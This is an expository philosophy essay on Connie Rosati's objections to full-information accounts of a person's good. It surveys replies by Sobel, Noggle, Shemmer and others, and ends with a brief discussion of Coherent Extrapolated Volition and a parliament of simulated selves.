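# Connie Rosati's critique of full-information accounts of a person's good

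## What is a full-information account of a person's good, and why did it appeal?

A full-information account is a theory of what makes a life go well for the person who lives it. Philosophers call this her well-being, her welfare or her good, and they distinguish it from moral goodness, since a kind act can leave the person who does it much worse off. On a full-information account, something is good for a person if she would want it for herself once she knew everything relevant about the lives open to her and made no errors of reasoning. Her actual self is the person as she is, with her present knowledge and concerns. The philosopher Connie Rosati called the imagined, fully informed version of her the "Ideal Advisor". What this advisor wants for the actual self is supposed to settle what is good for her.

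Rosati teaches philosophy and law at the University of Texas at Austin and works mainly on metaethics, ethics and the philosophy of law. In "Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good" (*Ethics*, 1995), she objected that an Ideal Advisor may have no authority over the actual self and, separately, that the idea of such an Advisor may not be coherent.

Rosati starts with a kind of choice that many people face, such as between a religious life and a secular one, or between a career in the arts and a career in business. Whichever life someone picks will shape what she cares about. After twenty years of it, she will probably value what it offers and be glad she chose it, so her later approval cannot show which life would have been better. Her present preference is not much help either, because she has lived neither life and may picture both of them badly. Defenders of full-information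 accounts hope for a better standpoint, that of someone who knows what each life would be like from the inside but has not yet been shaped by either. Such a person could compare the two lives, and her preference would rank them.

### From Mill to Brandt

Full-information accounts grew out of dissatisfaction with the simpler idea that whatever a person desires is good for her. As David Sobel pointed out in *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009), people can desire what is bad for them and fail to desire what is good for them. A woman may long to marry her high school sweetheart though they are incompatible and the marriage would make her miserable. A person who has never tasted pineapple may have no desire for it, though she would love it if she tried it. Sobel credits John Stuart Mill with inspiring full-information accounts. On Mill's test, if someone fully acquainted with two options prefers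 one of them for its own sake, moral considerations aside, that option does more for her well-being.

Henry Sidgwick worked the idea out in more detail in *The Methods of Ethics*. He noticed that desire aims only at apparent good, since what a person desires may disappoint her when she gets it. He therefore tied a person's good to what she would desire if she had "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual" of what attaining it would be like. The forecast has to be emotional because foreseeing an outcome may have too little effect on what a person wants if she does not also feel it in advance. Sidgwick's example is a man who drinks champagne even though he knows it will disagree with him.

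Sidgwick also faced a problem close to Rosati's. He denied that a man who never regrets a choice must have chosen well, because some conduct changes what people want and leaves them satisfied with less. A man might live to the end as a "contented pig" when he could have been something better. Sidgwick therefore proposed that a man's good on the whole is what he would want now, before any course of action had changed him, if he could foresee where every course open to him led and fully imagine each one. He admitted that this was too elaborate to be what people ordinarily mean by their good. He also thought it truer to common sense to add that the desire for one's own good carries a dictate of reason. But he saw an attraction in leaving the dictate out, because the definition would then rest on facts alone, actual or hypothetical, with no separate judgment of value.

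John Rawls applied Sidgwick's idea to whole plans of life in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). For Rawls, a person's good depends on the plan she would choose after careful reflection if she knew all the relevant facts and understood what it would be like to carry out each plan.

Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), gave the idea a psychological form. He called a person's desires rational if they would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", a process in which she repeatedly brings the relevant information to mind, as vividly as possible and at suitable moments. The process relies only on facts and logic, and nobody tells her what she ought to want.

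Brandt counted only available information, which may fall well short of everything. This difference affects which views Rosati's criticism applies to. Many philosophers tie a person's good to what she would want with better information, but not all of these informed-desire views require complete information. In a review of Rosati's paper, Kurt Norlin (1995) stressed that she argues only against accounts on which the person knows everything about her options. He thought Rosati might accept an account that required only what a person is capable of knowing.

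### Railton's version

Peter Railton's formulation became the standard one for critics to discuss. In "Facts and Values" (1986) he held that what is good for someone is whatever that person "would want himself to want, or to pursue" if he could think about his present situation while "fully and vividly informed about himself and his circumstances", with no cognitive error and no lapse of instrumental rationality. (Instrumental rationality is competence in fitting means to ends.)

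In *Moral Realism*, Railton (1986) illustrated this with Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill in a foreign country and craves milk. Lonnie is dehydrated but does not know it, and milk would make him worse. Railton imagines "Lonnie-Plus", who has complete knowledge of Lonnie's body, tastes and circumstances. Lonnie-Plus knows that clear fluids would help and that Lonnie would not much enjoy drinking them. Weighing both, he would want to want clear fluids if he were in Lonnie's place. Clear fluids are therefore good for Lonnie, although he wants milk.

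Railton added that this is true because of the facts about Lonnie's constitution and situation, not because of what Lonnie-Plus wants. The informed self's wants therefore seem to indicate what is good for a person rather than determine it. Sobel, by contrast, describes full-information accounts as holding that the informed preferences themselves determine what an option is worth to the actual person.

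Railton's formula concerns what the informed self wants for the actual self, not what it wants for itself, because becoming fully informed changes a person's needs and tastes. Yonatan Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, describes a man whose informed self has tasted many good wines, has developed a fine palate, and wants an expensive bottle. The man himself has an ordinary palate, and the pleasure he would get from the bottle is not worth the price. If the informed self's wants for itself determined the man's good, the expensive bottle would be good for him, which seems wrong. An informed self choosing on the man's behalf can allow for his palate and pick something cheaper. In Railton's own example, the informed self wants no more information because there is no more to have, while the actual self may need a good deal.

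Shemmer thinks the wine case also exposes a gap in the account. The informed self has to adjust its wants to suit someone else's situation, and Railton does not say by what standard. If the rule is to drop whatever the actual self would not enjoy, the account relies on the ideas of pleasure and well-being it was meant to explain. Requiring the informed self to be benevolent has the same problem, since benevolence is concern for someone's well-being.

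Railton has a partial answer in the wording of "Moral Realism", where the informed self considers what it would want to want if it stepped into the actual self's shoes. On that wording, it need not act as a benefactor. But stepping into someone's shoes creates another difficulty, which *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007), a post on a philosophy blog, illustrates with an example from a class discussion. (The conditional fallacy is the mistake of defining something by what would happen under a condition that itself alters the thing.) Suppose a man's strongest desire is never to become less intelligent than he has been, and that he would rather die. His informed self may well share this desire, but taking the man's place would make it far less intelligent, so it would want to die. The man himself has lost no intelligence, and death is plainly not in his interest. One repair the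 post suggests is to let the informed self keep its knowledge but reason as if it is, and always has been, in the man's condition.

Railton expected some interference of this kind. He compared it to the way asking people about their preferences can change the preferences they express, and he took it as grounds for caution rather than scepticism. He also considered whether there is any definite fact about what a person with complete knowledge would want. He suggested starting with small changes. We seem to know how Lonnie's desires would change if he learned what milk would do to him, and a long series of such limited changes might lead to full information. This works only if the order in which a person learns things makes no difference in the end, which Railton acknowledged was a big "if".

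### What made the account attractive

In "Full-Information Theories of Individual Good" (1995), Don Loeb found two intuitions behind full-information accounts: that a person's good must have some connection with her motives, and that motives improve when they rest on better information. The accounts seem to fit both, since they define a person's good as what she herself would want if she had the best information.

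Railton gave the best-known statement of the intuition about motives. He wrote in "Facts and Values" that what is intrinsically valuable for a person must connect with something she would find compelling or attractive, at least if she were rational and aware. He thought that a view on which her good might fail to engage her in any such way would be "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good". James Fanciullo, in *Alienation, Engagement, and Welfare*, gives an example of what Railton seems to have had in mind. Ann finds her job meaningless, her family treats her badly, and her religion only shames her. It would be strange to insist that her job, family and religion are good for her all the same.

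Philosophers often quote Railton's remark, but they disagree about what it requires. On a common reading, nothing is good for a person unless she takes a valuing attitude towards that very thing. Fanciullo objects that infants and cats do not seem to value anything in this sense, though things can be good or bad for them. He requires only some positive feeling in connection with the thing. Railton's wording is looser than either reading, and because it includes the qualification "if he were rational and aware", it does not require that a person's good already appeal to her as she is.

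The way people doubt their own desires supports the intuition about information. Someone who wants a thing but wonders whether it would be good for her usually suspects that she knows too little, or that a few striking features have carried her away. Railton observed that her doubt would presumably ease if she learned that, with full information, she would still want herself to want the thing, and would grow if she learned the opposite. He thought it was enough that people do react this way, and did not claim that logic compels them to.

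David Enoch questioned whether the two intuitions fit together. In "Why Idealize?" (2005), he compared improving a person's desires to improving a watch. Changing the battery makes sense because the time does not depend on what the watch shows. If the watch's reading determined the time, there would be nothing to correct. Enoch argued that people who believe desires make things good likewise have no reason to improve the desires first, unless they secretly think the desires track some independent fact about value. He added that Railton's point about engagement concerns people as they actually are, not their ideal advisors.

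Sobel's "Subjectivism and Idealization" is a reply to Enoch. Sobel agrees that information brings independent facts into view, but he thinks these are facts about what an option would be like, not about how good it is. He compares this to a careful test to find someone's favourite flavour of ice cream. The testers cleanse her palate between samples, vary the order, and make sure that no toothpaste lingers. These steps only ensure that she is reacting to the ice cream, and don't presuppose that some flavour is the right answer. Sobel thinks desires work similarly. When a person wants something because she has a false picture of it, her desire is in a sense not for the thing itself but for the thing "as it is falsely imagined to be". Someone who thinks that desires determine a person's good therefore has her own reason to prefer informed desires.

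Sobel also denies that a person's informed desires are alien to that person. Visitors to a town ask locals where to eat and do not feel threatened by the thought that the answer might change what they want.

This seems a good answer to Enoch, at least where the informed person and the actual one have much the same tastes. It is less clear whether it works for other cases. Sobel grants that the analogy lends little support to desire-based theories outside matters of taste. Rosati was also interested in choices that change a person's tastes, such as the choice between a religious life and a secular one. The ice cream test is different because, as Norlin notes, a person can eat liquorice rather than peach and end up with the same tastes either way. Sobel's rationale also depends on the informed person having Sidgwick's perfect forecast of each option. He accepts that an account that cannot guarantee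 this loses the rationale, and he leaves open whether anyone could have such a forecast of every life open to her, a doubt he had raised in 1994.

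## Why might a fully informed self have no authority over the actual person?

Rosati's first argument sets aside the doubt about whether anyone could know every life open to her from the inside. Suppose that the Ideal Advisor is possible and has all the knowledge Sidgwick and Railton wanted. Rosati argued that the actual person may still have no reason to care what this Advisor wants for her. The argument runs roughly as follows:

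1. Something can be good for a person only if it connects with what she cares about.
2. To appreciate fully the lives open to her, her Advisor needs capacities, including emotional ones, that she may lack.
3. Gaining those capacities changes what a person cares about.
4. So the Advisor may want things for the actual person that leave her cold, and she may not care that the Advisor wants them.
5. Where that happens, the Advisor's wants do not connect with her concerns, and so (by step 1) they do not settle what is good for her.

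Defenders of full-information accounts will find it awkward to reject step 1, since Railton himself makes much the same point in his remark about alienation. Others do reject it, such as Sarch (2010), who denies that a person's good must be something she is capable of caring about.

A defender might try to resist step 2 by giving the Advisor more facts without changing its character. Noggle (1999), in *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*, shows why it is hard to stop at facts, and credits Rosati with much of the idea. A lonely man who has never thought of getting a cat would want one if he knew what good company cats are, so missing facts matter. But a person can believe friends who say that opera would enrich his life and still not want to go until he has heard some. Some tastes also take training, and others need a different temperament. Someone may be too impatient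 to appreciate being a parent, though he could become more patient and find it immensely rewarding. In each case the person seems to be missing out, much as the man without a cat is. A defender who corrects for ignorance but not for impatience needs a reason to treat them differently.

Norlin illustrates the rest of the argument with a person who lacks empathy and freely points out her friends' faults and failures. Her Advisor has to understand the discomfort she causes, which requires empathizing with her friends, and it may then want her to keep quiet. But she may be unmoved to learn this. Norlin compares her to someone who hates chocolate and has no need to order black bottom pie just because an imaginary, chocolate-obsessed self wants her to.

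The comparison is a little unfair to Railton. His Advisor considers the actual self's tastes when deciding what to want for her, so it would not prescribe chocolate pie to someone who hates chocolate. If the blunt woman enjoys company, it could also give her a reason to change that she would recognise, by warning her that she is about to lose that company. The case is harder if her bluntness deprives her of nothing she cares about, and the Advisor wants her to change because its own empathy leads it to think a life of closeness to other people is richer. Considering her present tastes does not help here, because the question is whether she would be better off with different ones.

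### Ordinary optimal conditions

People can fail to care about things for bad reasons. Someone in the first days of grief may care about nothing, but it would be absurd to conclude that nothing is good for her. So Rosati did not let a passing mood decide what is good for a person. She wrote of "ordinary optimal conditions", in which a person is awake, thinking rationally, free of emotional distress and aware of the information available to her. These are the best conditions people can normally reach for thinking about their own good.

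They fix the point from which the actual person judges her Advisor. If she had to judge from the Advisor's own position, the test would rule nothing out, since the Advisor already cares about what it wants. If she could judge in any state, she could reject good advice because she was exhausted or panicking. In a passage Shemmer quotes, Rosati required only that it matter to the actual person to learn that she would come to care about a thing under ideal conditions. The thing itself need not attract her yet. Railton's dehydrated traveller might still dislike clear fluids but take notice when he learns that, with complete knowledge, he would want himself to drink them.

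The woman without empathy could pass this test too. She might find tact tedious but still take her Advisor's wishes seriously. Rosati argues that she might not, even when calm, rational and aware of everything she can readily find out. A defender of full-information accounts could not then blame her indifference on tiredness or faulty reasoning. Noggle quotes the philosopher Mark Johnston, who thought that a person could coherently reply "So what?" on hearing how an ideal observer's evaluation differs from her own.

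Norlin treated whether real people would care what their Advisors wanted as an empirical question and did not pursue it. Railton's point that people's doubts ease when they learn what they would want with full information is some evidence against Rosati, but probably not enough. A full-information account is a theory of everyone's good, so even a few calm and rational people who did not care what their Advisors wanted would be a problem for it.

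It is also hard to interpret people's claims that they would defer to a fully informed self. Noggle points out that someone with a core commitment to a value will typically refuse to believe that an ideal observer would reject it, just as people assume that an ideal observer would share their beliefs. People who say they would defer may therefore be picturing a fully informed self who agrees with them on everything important. It would be stronger evidence of authority if someone accepted that her Advisor rejected what she most cares about and still deferred.

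### Who would the Advisor have to be?

A defender might reply that the Advisor is the person herself with more knowledge, and that most people care what they would want if they knew more. This reply works only if the Advisor is the same person as the actual self in the relevant sense, the Advisor cares about her, and she can care about its verdict. Only the last of these conditions is clearly Rosati's.

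Rosati allowed that a person might object that the fully informed self is "not really her". But as Shemmer notes, she did not think the two had to be the same person in the ordinary sense. She thought we can give authority to whoever occupies the informed standpoint, so long as that standpoint addresses the concerns that made us look for a bird's-eye view. Rosati worried more that becoming fully informed would change someone's personality in so many ways that nobody could be sure it had not given her repugnant traits.

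"The same person" can mean qualitatively or numerically the same, a usual distinction that Mitrouchev and Buonomo (2023) explain in *Identity, ethics and behavioural welfare economics*. Two sheets of paper are qualitatively identical if they resemble each other exactly, but things are numerically identical only if they are one and the same thing. A woman of sixty is numerically the same person she was at twenty, though her character and concerns may have changed almost completely.

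Noggle argues that numerical identity is not what matters for well-being. He can imagine events that would turn him into a Jesuit monk or a neo-Nazi while leaving him the same human being. He would feel alienated from the neo-Nazi and disgusted by him, even though this man was once Robert Noggle. Noggle calls the kind of sameness that matters "integrity". A change preserves a person's integrity if it preserves the character, values and commitments that make her who she is. Becoming the Advisor seems unlikely to preserve it, because the Advisor has to see life from the standpoint of everyone she might become, including people she would despise.

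Mitrouchev and Buonomo ask whether a theory of personal identity could settle which self has authority. They write for economists, who have to decide which preferences to count when people change their minds. Their example is John, who cannot decide whether to continue his academic career or leave it to travel the world. They argue that it makes little sense to give one of John's preferences authority over the other until we know what makes him a single individual over time. They examine psychological, physical, narrative and sociological answers, and find no consensus on any of them.

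Even if we agreed on what makes John one person over time, we would not know which preference is best for him. Mitrouchev and Buonomo say only that the answer would inform the choice. If psychological relations such as rational preferences make him one person, an economist might treat his later wish to leave academia as a mistake. If the story he tells about himself makes him one person, an academic career might be better for him at first and travelling better later.

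This seems right, and it limits how far identity can support the Advisor's authority. If John survives his change of mind, both preferences are his, so their being his is no reason to favour either. The Advisor is also a version of the person that might have existed, rather than a later stage of anyone's life, so a theory about persisting through time does not directly apply to it.

Shemmer explains why the Advisor must also care about the actual self. Suppose an informed self wants leisure for itself and hard work for its actual counterpart. We would suspect it of a perverse wish to see her suffer, rather than conclude that hard work is good for her. Being the same person does not rule this out, since people sometimes despise who they used to be. Requiring the informed self to be benevolent brings back the circularity that Shemmer found in the wine case. It also would not give the informed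 self authority over her, since a missionary may care deeply about someone and still want for her a life that she sees no point in.

### What kind of person to be

Rosati also raised an objection about personal ideals, which Beaulieu (1997) explains and tries to answer in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, a master's thesis in philosophy. On Rosati's reading, a full-information account identifies a person with her current motives and works out what they would become with better information. But she may have ideals that conflict with those motives. Suppose an ambitious man suspects that he ought to be gentler and less driven. He may not be impressed to learn that a better-informed version of his ambitious self would still want a promotion, because he is wondering whether to go on being ambitious.

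Rosati made a related point in a companion paper, "Naturalism, Normativity, and the Open Question Argument" (*Noûs*, 1995). The open question argument comes from G. E. Moore. Suppose someone defines the good as whatever people desire. It still makes sense to agree that people desire a thing and ask whether it is good, and Moore took this to show that the definition fails. Railton's account also defines a person's good in terms of natural facts. *In Defense of Naturalism* (2016), a student paper, reports that Rosati's *Noûs* paper argues that one can still wonder whether what Railton's account calls good for a person really is good for her.

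An open question does not refute a definition by itself. People could once sensibly ask whether water was H2O, and more chemistry would have settled the question. The ambitious man, however, might know exactly what his informed self would want for him and still not know whether to care about it, and more facts of the kind that Railton's account uses would not settle that.

Beaulieu replies that personal ideals are part of a person's motives, so a full-information account can consider them. This works fairly well for the ambitious man, who already wants to be gentler. It seems less helpful to someone who has no settled ideal and is trying to find one. Also, if an ideal is one motive among many, stronger desires may outweigh it, but people often use their ideals to judge which desires should count.

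Beaulieu also argues that becoming fully informed changes a person in beneficial ways. If "beneficial" means good for the person, the argument is circular, because the account is supposed to define a person's good. If it means only that the changes make her judgments more accurate, the woman without empathy can agree that they do and still not care.

Noggle's solution is to change less of the person. He pictures her beliefs and desires as a web, with her central projects, values and convictions at the core and her passing wants and everyday beliefs near the edge. Correcting the edge can serve the desires at the core without changing who she is. The lonely man's good includes a cat because a cat would give him the companionship he already wants. But we may not ask what he would want after a religious conversion, because that would change the core.

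Noggle's account gives the informed self authority by keeping it close to the actual self. It is no longer a full-information account, so he concedes much of Rosati's argument. He also accepts that people ask what kind of person to become, but he thinks this is mostly a different question. He compares it to chess, where a player looking for the best move has to think within the rules, and whether to play checkers instead is a separate matter. Similarly, questions about well-being arise within a particular person's outlook. We typically turn to moral ideals, or to something like Aristotle's picture of a life worth living, to choose between very different lives.

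When Noggle presented the paper in 1996, Rosati responded with the case of a devoted follower of Ayn Rand, whom Noggle calls Randy. Randy has memorised *The Virtue of Selfishness* and organised his life around it, but he is not entirely happy. He has trouble making and keeping friends, is puzzled that even his family find him rude and dogmatic, and would like to be less isolated. His deepest commitment seems to be making his life go worse for him, which is hard to explain if that commitment helps to define his good.

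Noggle answers that Randy has two core values, his creed and friendship, and cannot satisfy both, so he may have to consider giving one up. Whether to do so is somewhere between a question about what would improve his life and a question about who to be, and he can use his other values to answer it. This is a reasonable account of Randy as Rosati described him, but it depends on his already craving friendship. If Randy were just as isolated but did not mind, Noggle could say that he might be a better person with friends, or lead a more admirable life, but not that he would be better off. Some readers will accept this, but others will think that Randy is missing something good for him, and that kind of thought is what made full-information accounts appealing.

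### Advice the actual person could accept

Shemmer tries to restrict the advice that a fully informed self gives, without limiting what it knows. Suppose a man is about to drink bitter lemonade, which he dislikes, because he believes it is gin. It would be odd for his informed self to want him simply to stop wanting the drink, since nothing in his own mind could explain the sudden change. Imagining that he has all the information does not help, because he and his informed self would then be the same. Shemmer concludes that the informed self should want him to have only those desires that he could rationally adopt on learning of its wishes. The informed self must have a justification for those wishes that he, or someone he has good reason to trust, could understand.

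An informed self's advice works well when it serves something the person already wants. Evidence could convince a man that his glass contains petrol, for example, and he would rather not die. But advice that rests on experience alone works badly. Suppose the only ice cream someone has eaten is chocolate, but their informed self has tried vanilla and loved it. Shemmer argues that tasting vanilla caused the informed self's preference but gives the actual person no reason to share it.

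An obvious objection is that the actual person wants to enjoy what she eats. Shemmer replies that desire-based theories were meant to explain pleasure, so they cannot take it for granted. This reply seems too quick, because a wish to enjoy one's food is a desire like any other, and the theory is free to count it. But Shemmer also argues that even if the informed self reports exactly the kind of delight that the actual person already values, neither the actual person nor anyone she trusts can check that the two experiences feel the same.

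Shemmer recognises that the restriction has a serious drawback. A man who hates gay people might have an informed self who has spent two weeks stuck on an island with a gay man. The informed self now respects gay people, wants to move to San Francisco, and thinks that prejudice is holding back the actual man's happiness. Most of us would agree that the man would be better off without the prejudice. But he would think that the island had made his informed self insane, and he has no grounds for believing otherwise. On the restricted account, losing the prejudice is therefore not part of his good. Shemmer thinks we must either give up the analysis or revise our intuitions about well-being. The restriction makes an Advisor's advice easier to accept, but it excludes much of the advice that would make an Advisor worth consulting.

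Horne (2022), in *Too many cooks*, gives the actual person a larger role. Horne argues that each of us has many ideal selves, because a person's present desires can develop in different directions without any error. For example, Greenie cares strongly about the environment. With full information and perfect reasoning, she might become a conservationist, a climate scientist, a green-technology banker or an eco-terrorist. These selves would disagree about what she should do. Horne holds that the one most like her has no special authority, because each of them is Greenie with better information and no mistakes.

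Horne considers letting the ideal selves vote, but the calculations would be far beyond most people, and Greenie could know the result and rationally be unmoved by it. Horne prefers to let her choose. If she knew about all her ideal selves, she would choose to be one of them, and she should do what that self would want for her. That self then acts like a trustee, using its own judgment on her behalf.

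Horne argues that Greenie can have the final say, even though she is flawed and poorly informed, because full information and good reasoning have already ruled out the mistaken options. The remaining options are equally rational, so the choice is up to her. Horne admits that some people might find all their ideal selves alienating, but expects such people to be very rare, since every ideal self develops from the actual person's desires.

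Rosati's argument gives some reason to doubt this. If nobody can be fully informed about friendship without empathy, then every ideal self of the woman without empathy will have it. She can choose among these selves, but none will share her indifference. It is also unclear how well she could judge them, since Rosati thinks she lacks the capacity to appreciate the lives she would be comparing.

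## Could one person fully appreciate every life she might lead?

In her argument about authority, Rosati assumed that an Ideal Advisor could exist. In her second argument, she questioned this assumption, doubting that anyone could fully appreciate all the lives open to a person and still have a settled character from which to prefer one of them.

Some choices between lives change a person's tastes, unlike a choice between flavours of ice cream. Norlin explains Rosati's point with someone who could either spend her life attending sympathetically to other people or live in "resolute obtuseness". Her choice would cultivate or stifle the sensibilities she would later use to judge it. After years of attending to other people, she would probably find the obtuse life cold, but after years of obtuseness, she might not notice anything missing and might find sympathetic people tiresome.

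To rank the two lives, her Advisor has to appreciate what each is like for the person who lives it, so descriptions of them are not enough. It has to be responsive to other people's feelings to appreciate the sympathetic life, and unresponsive to them to appreciate the obtuse one. A sensitive person who imagines ignoring her friends will imagine feeling guilty, but the obtuse person doesn't feel guilty. The Advisor therefore has to be able to take on either character and shed it again, which is why Norlin calls it "chameleon-like".

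But the Advisor also has to prefer one life to the other, and it is hard to see where this preference would come from. If it keeps the sympathetic character while it decides, it will probably favour the sympathetic life, and we will learn only which character it kept. The same is true if it keeps the obtuse character. If it keeps neither, it seems to have no personality on which to base a preference.

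A defender of full-information accounts could have the Advisor return to the actual person's character before choosing. But the Advisor would then be judging lives with a character that may be unable to appreciate them. Someone torn between a religious life and a secular one, for example, would want an Advisor partly because she doesn't trust her present outlook to decide.

Shemmer summarizes the objection, which he attributes to both Rosati and David Sobel. To decide which way of experiencing an event is best, a fully informed person would have to occupy conflicting points of view at the same time, but occupying one rules out occupying the other. Shemmer thinks the objection succeeds against Railton's account as it is usually stated, but not against his own restricted version.

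### Living the lives in turn

In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, published the year before Rosati's paper, Sobel (1994) considered whether an Advisor who cannot occupy two conflicting points of view at once could occupy them one after the other. He concluded that the full-information approach was "unworkable". He argued that some lives can be evaluated only by someone who has experienced them, and that experiencing one life can leave a person unable to experience another without bias.

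Suppose first that the Advisor remembers each life as it goes on to the next. Its memories will then affect how it experiences every later life. Sobel illustrated this with first kisses. A person has many possible first kisses, but once the Advisor has experienced one, it can no longer experience another as somebody who has never kissed anyone. Whole lives raise the same problem. Part of what it is like to spend a contented life in one village may be never having known anywhere else, and an Advisor who remembers ten cities cannot have that experience.

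Alternatively, the Advisor could forget each life before starting the next and recover all its memories at the end. In *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, Luke Muehlhauser and Chris Williamson (2013) summarise two objections Sobel made to this version. First, suddenly remembering a life, from an outlook informed by a great many others, may be very unlike living it. The Advisor might remember that it once loved its village but be unable to recover what it loved. Second, the process might drive the Advisor insane. Requiring it to stay sane may not help, because perhaps anyone similar enough to the actual person to set the standard for her good would go insane.

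The objection about insanity seems the weaker of the two, since a defender can always imagine a sturdier mind. But a mind that could calmly absorb thousands of lifetimes would be very unlike the actual person's, and that person would have even more reason to ask why its wishes should matter to her. The objection about memory is harder to avoid. Beaulieu replies to Rosati that a good enough memory would let the Advisor appreciate differing viewpoints. This is somewhat plausible, since people who have lost their faith can often remember vividly what it was like to pray. Still, they remember it as people who no longer believe, and they disagree about whether they were better off before.

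Sobel also objected that a person's outlook changes over time, so she has many fully informed selves, and they may give her conflicting advice. Choosing one looks arbitrary, and combining their advice requires a rule for trading one self's wishes against another's. Sobel's other objection was that an Advisor used to a nearly perfect existence might decide that the actual person would be better off dead. Muehlhauser and Williamson compare this to how someone might view her own life after an accident had severely damaged her mind. She might judge it by what she had lost and fail to see how good it still was.

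Sobel was mainly concerned with whether anyone could gather all this information without distorting it, while Rosati was more concerned with who would be left to form a preference afterwards. One possible reply draws on the philosopher David Lewis, who, Sobel notes, required only perfectly accurate powers of imagination, not complete factual knowledge. If the Advisor could imagine each life perfectly without living it, it would not need to sample lives in any order or forget any of them. This would answer much of Sobel's argument but not Rosati's, because the Advisor would still need a character from which to react to what it imagined.

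Sobel also had moral theory in mind. Consequentialists typically judge how well each person's life goes and then combine the results. He thought critics had focused on the combining and paid too little attention to whether anyone could make the initial judgments.

In *Deliberators Must Be Imperfect*, Baker finds a different problem with omniscient agents. Such an agent would already know everything it was going to do, and could know this from facts about its brain and the laws of nature, without having made up its mind. Baker argues that it could not rationally deliberate, because it would have nothing left to decide. His target is the view that perfectly rational, omniscient agents explain all of our practical reasons, and he leaves open whether the argument also threatens accounts of a person's good such as Railton's. It may not, since an Ideal Advisor forms wishes about the actual person's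 life and perhaps need not know its own future. But the argument shows why it is risky to perfect each part of good deliberation separately and assume the parts will still fit together.

### Is the Advisor impossible, or only hard to imagine?

Norlin complained that Rosati never shows that an Ideal Advisor is impossible and can only insist that trying to imagine one leads to vexing problems. This objection seems fair, though limited. Something can be possible even if people cannot imagine it, just as mathematicians can describe a four-dimensional cube without contradiction though nobody can picture one.

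However, Rosati may not need to prove that such an Advisor is impossible. On a full-information account, a person's good depends on what her Advisor would want. Suppose we could fill in the Advisor's character in several equally reasonable ways, and the resulting versions wanted different things. Each version might be possible, but there would be no fact about what "the" Advisor would want, so the account would not settle what was good for her.

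A defender of the full-information account could accept some of this. Most useful definitions have borderline cases, and perhaps neither of two very different lives is better for a person. The account might still work for Railton's dehydrated traveller, since choosing clear fluids over milk will not change who he is. But the idea of an Ideal Advisor was appealing partly because it could help people choose between lives that would change them, and the account seems least likely to determine which life is better in those cases.

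In 2009, Sobel still listed his own and Rosati's criticisms among the serious ones, but he thought the wider family of informed-desire accounts remained the most plausible theories of well-being.

### Asking for less information

Norlin proposes to solve the problem by dropping the requirement of full information. He starts from the standard account of colour, on which a thing is yellow if it would look yellow to a certain kind of person under certain conditions. By analogy, a thing is good for someone if it would look good to her under certain conditions. This doesn't require her to know everything, and perhaps she needs to know only what she is capable of knowing. Norlin thinks the choice between full and limited information is mostly a matter of working out details, though he suspects Rosati might disagree.

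This answers the coherence argument, because nobody has to appreciate every life. It also helps with the authority argument, since the informed person keeps more of the capacities and concerns she already has. But a lot depends on what "capable" means. If it covers only what a person can appreciate now, her good cannot include a life she would have to grow into. If it also covers what she could learn to appreciate, the original problem may return, because someone might be capable of learning to appreciate either the sympathetic life or the obtuse one, but not both.

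Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, defends a similar restriction, partly for the benefit of economists who judge people's welfare by their preferences. He distinguishes actual preferences, which people already have; informed preferences, which they can form with accurate information and careful judgment; and ideal preferences, which they would have with complete information and unlimited cognitive abilities. He calls theories based on ideal preferences "untenable", citing Rosati, Sobel and Loeb among their critics, and defends theories based on informed preferences.

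Since information comes in degrees, Fumagalli allows the amount a person needs to vary with the person and the choice. This is sensible for many everyday decisions, since someone buying a kettle does not need to know what it would be like to own every available kettle. It is less helpful for Rosati's cases, where people disagree about how much is enough. They may disagree, for example, about whether a person must know from the inside what a life of prayer is like before her preference about it counts. Fumagalli reports critics' complaint that it is difficult to choose the right standard without making value judgments, and this complaint seems especially pressing here.

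### Going back to actual desires

Mark Murphy proposed a more drastic solution in *The Simple Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (1999). He allowed that a modest information requirement might escape Sobel's and Rosati's criticisms. But he thought the usual reasons for any such requirement were weak, and that desire theorists should go back to basing a person's good on what she actually desires.

The obvious difficulty is that people want things that are bad for them, as when a woman longs to marry her incompatible high school sweetheart. Sobel describes a reply by Donald Hubin, who counts only what people actually desire for its own sake. The woman may really want a happy marriage and wrongly believe that this man will give her one. On Hubin's view, her later disappointment would be a sign that she had never wanted marriage to him for its own sake. With more information, she would learn how to get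 what she already wants, without having to acquire new basic desires.

This avoids both of Rosati's arguments because it has no Ideal Advisor who could be incoherent or lack authority. It is much less convincing when a choice will change what a person desires for its own sake. If her present desires decide which life is better, and she has never cared about music, then her own good gives her no reason to prefer a life in which she would come to love it, unless that life also serves something she cares about now. If the desires she would have in each life count too, we need some way to compare them.

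Krister Bykvist, in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, argues that how good a life is for someone depends on how she feels about it while leading it, and that how she would have felt about a life she never led is irrelevant to how good that life is for her. He concludes that we should stop using her preferences between two lives to decide which is better for her. This removes the need for a neutral judge, but someone whose life has taught her to be satisfied with very little may feel quite good about that life while leading it.

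### A parliament of selves

Another possibility is to replace the single Advisor with several, none of whom has to appreciate every life. Muehlhauser and Williamson explore this in connection with a proposal for choosing the goals of a very advanced AI. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, suggested that the AI should work out what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and should act where those wishes agree. For example, if Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, and the diamond is in box B, then in one sense Fred wants box B. Muehlhauser and Williamson adopt Rosati's term "Ideal Advisor" and point out that working out humanity's wishes might first require working out each individual's, which would raise Sobel's objections. But they see Yudkowsky's proposal as a procedure for finding out what people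 value, which can be useful even if it is sometimes wrong. An Ideal Advisor theory, by contrast, defines what is good for a person, so it has to give a plausible answer in every case.

Muehlhauser and Williamson, inspired by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, suggest simulating many versions of a person, starting from different times in her life and developing along different paths. Some would form a parliament and vote and trade with one another. Nobody would have to live a long series of lives and forget them, and the voting would turn conflicting advice into a single decision. Muehlhauser and Williamson concede that members might still think the actual person better off dead. They also worry that a randomly chosen parliament might be full of people whose lives had driven them mad, and that the simulated selves might matter morally.

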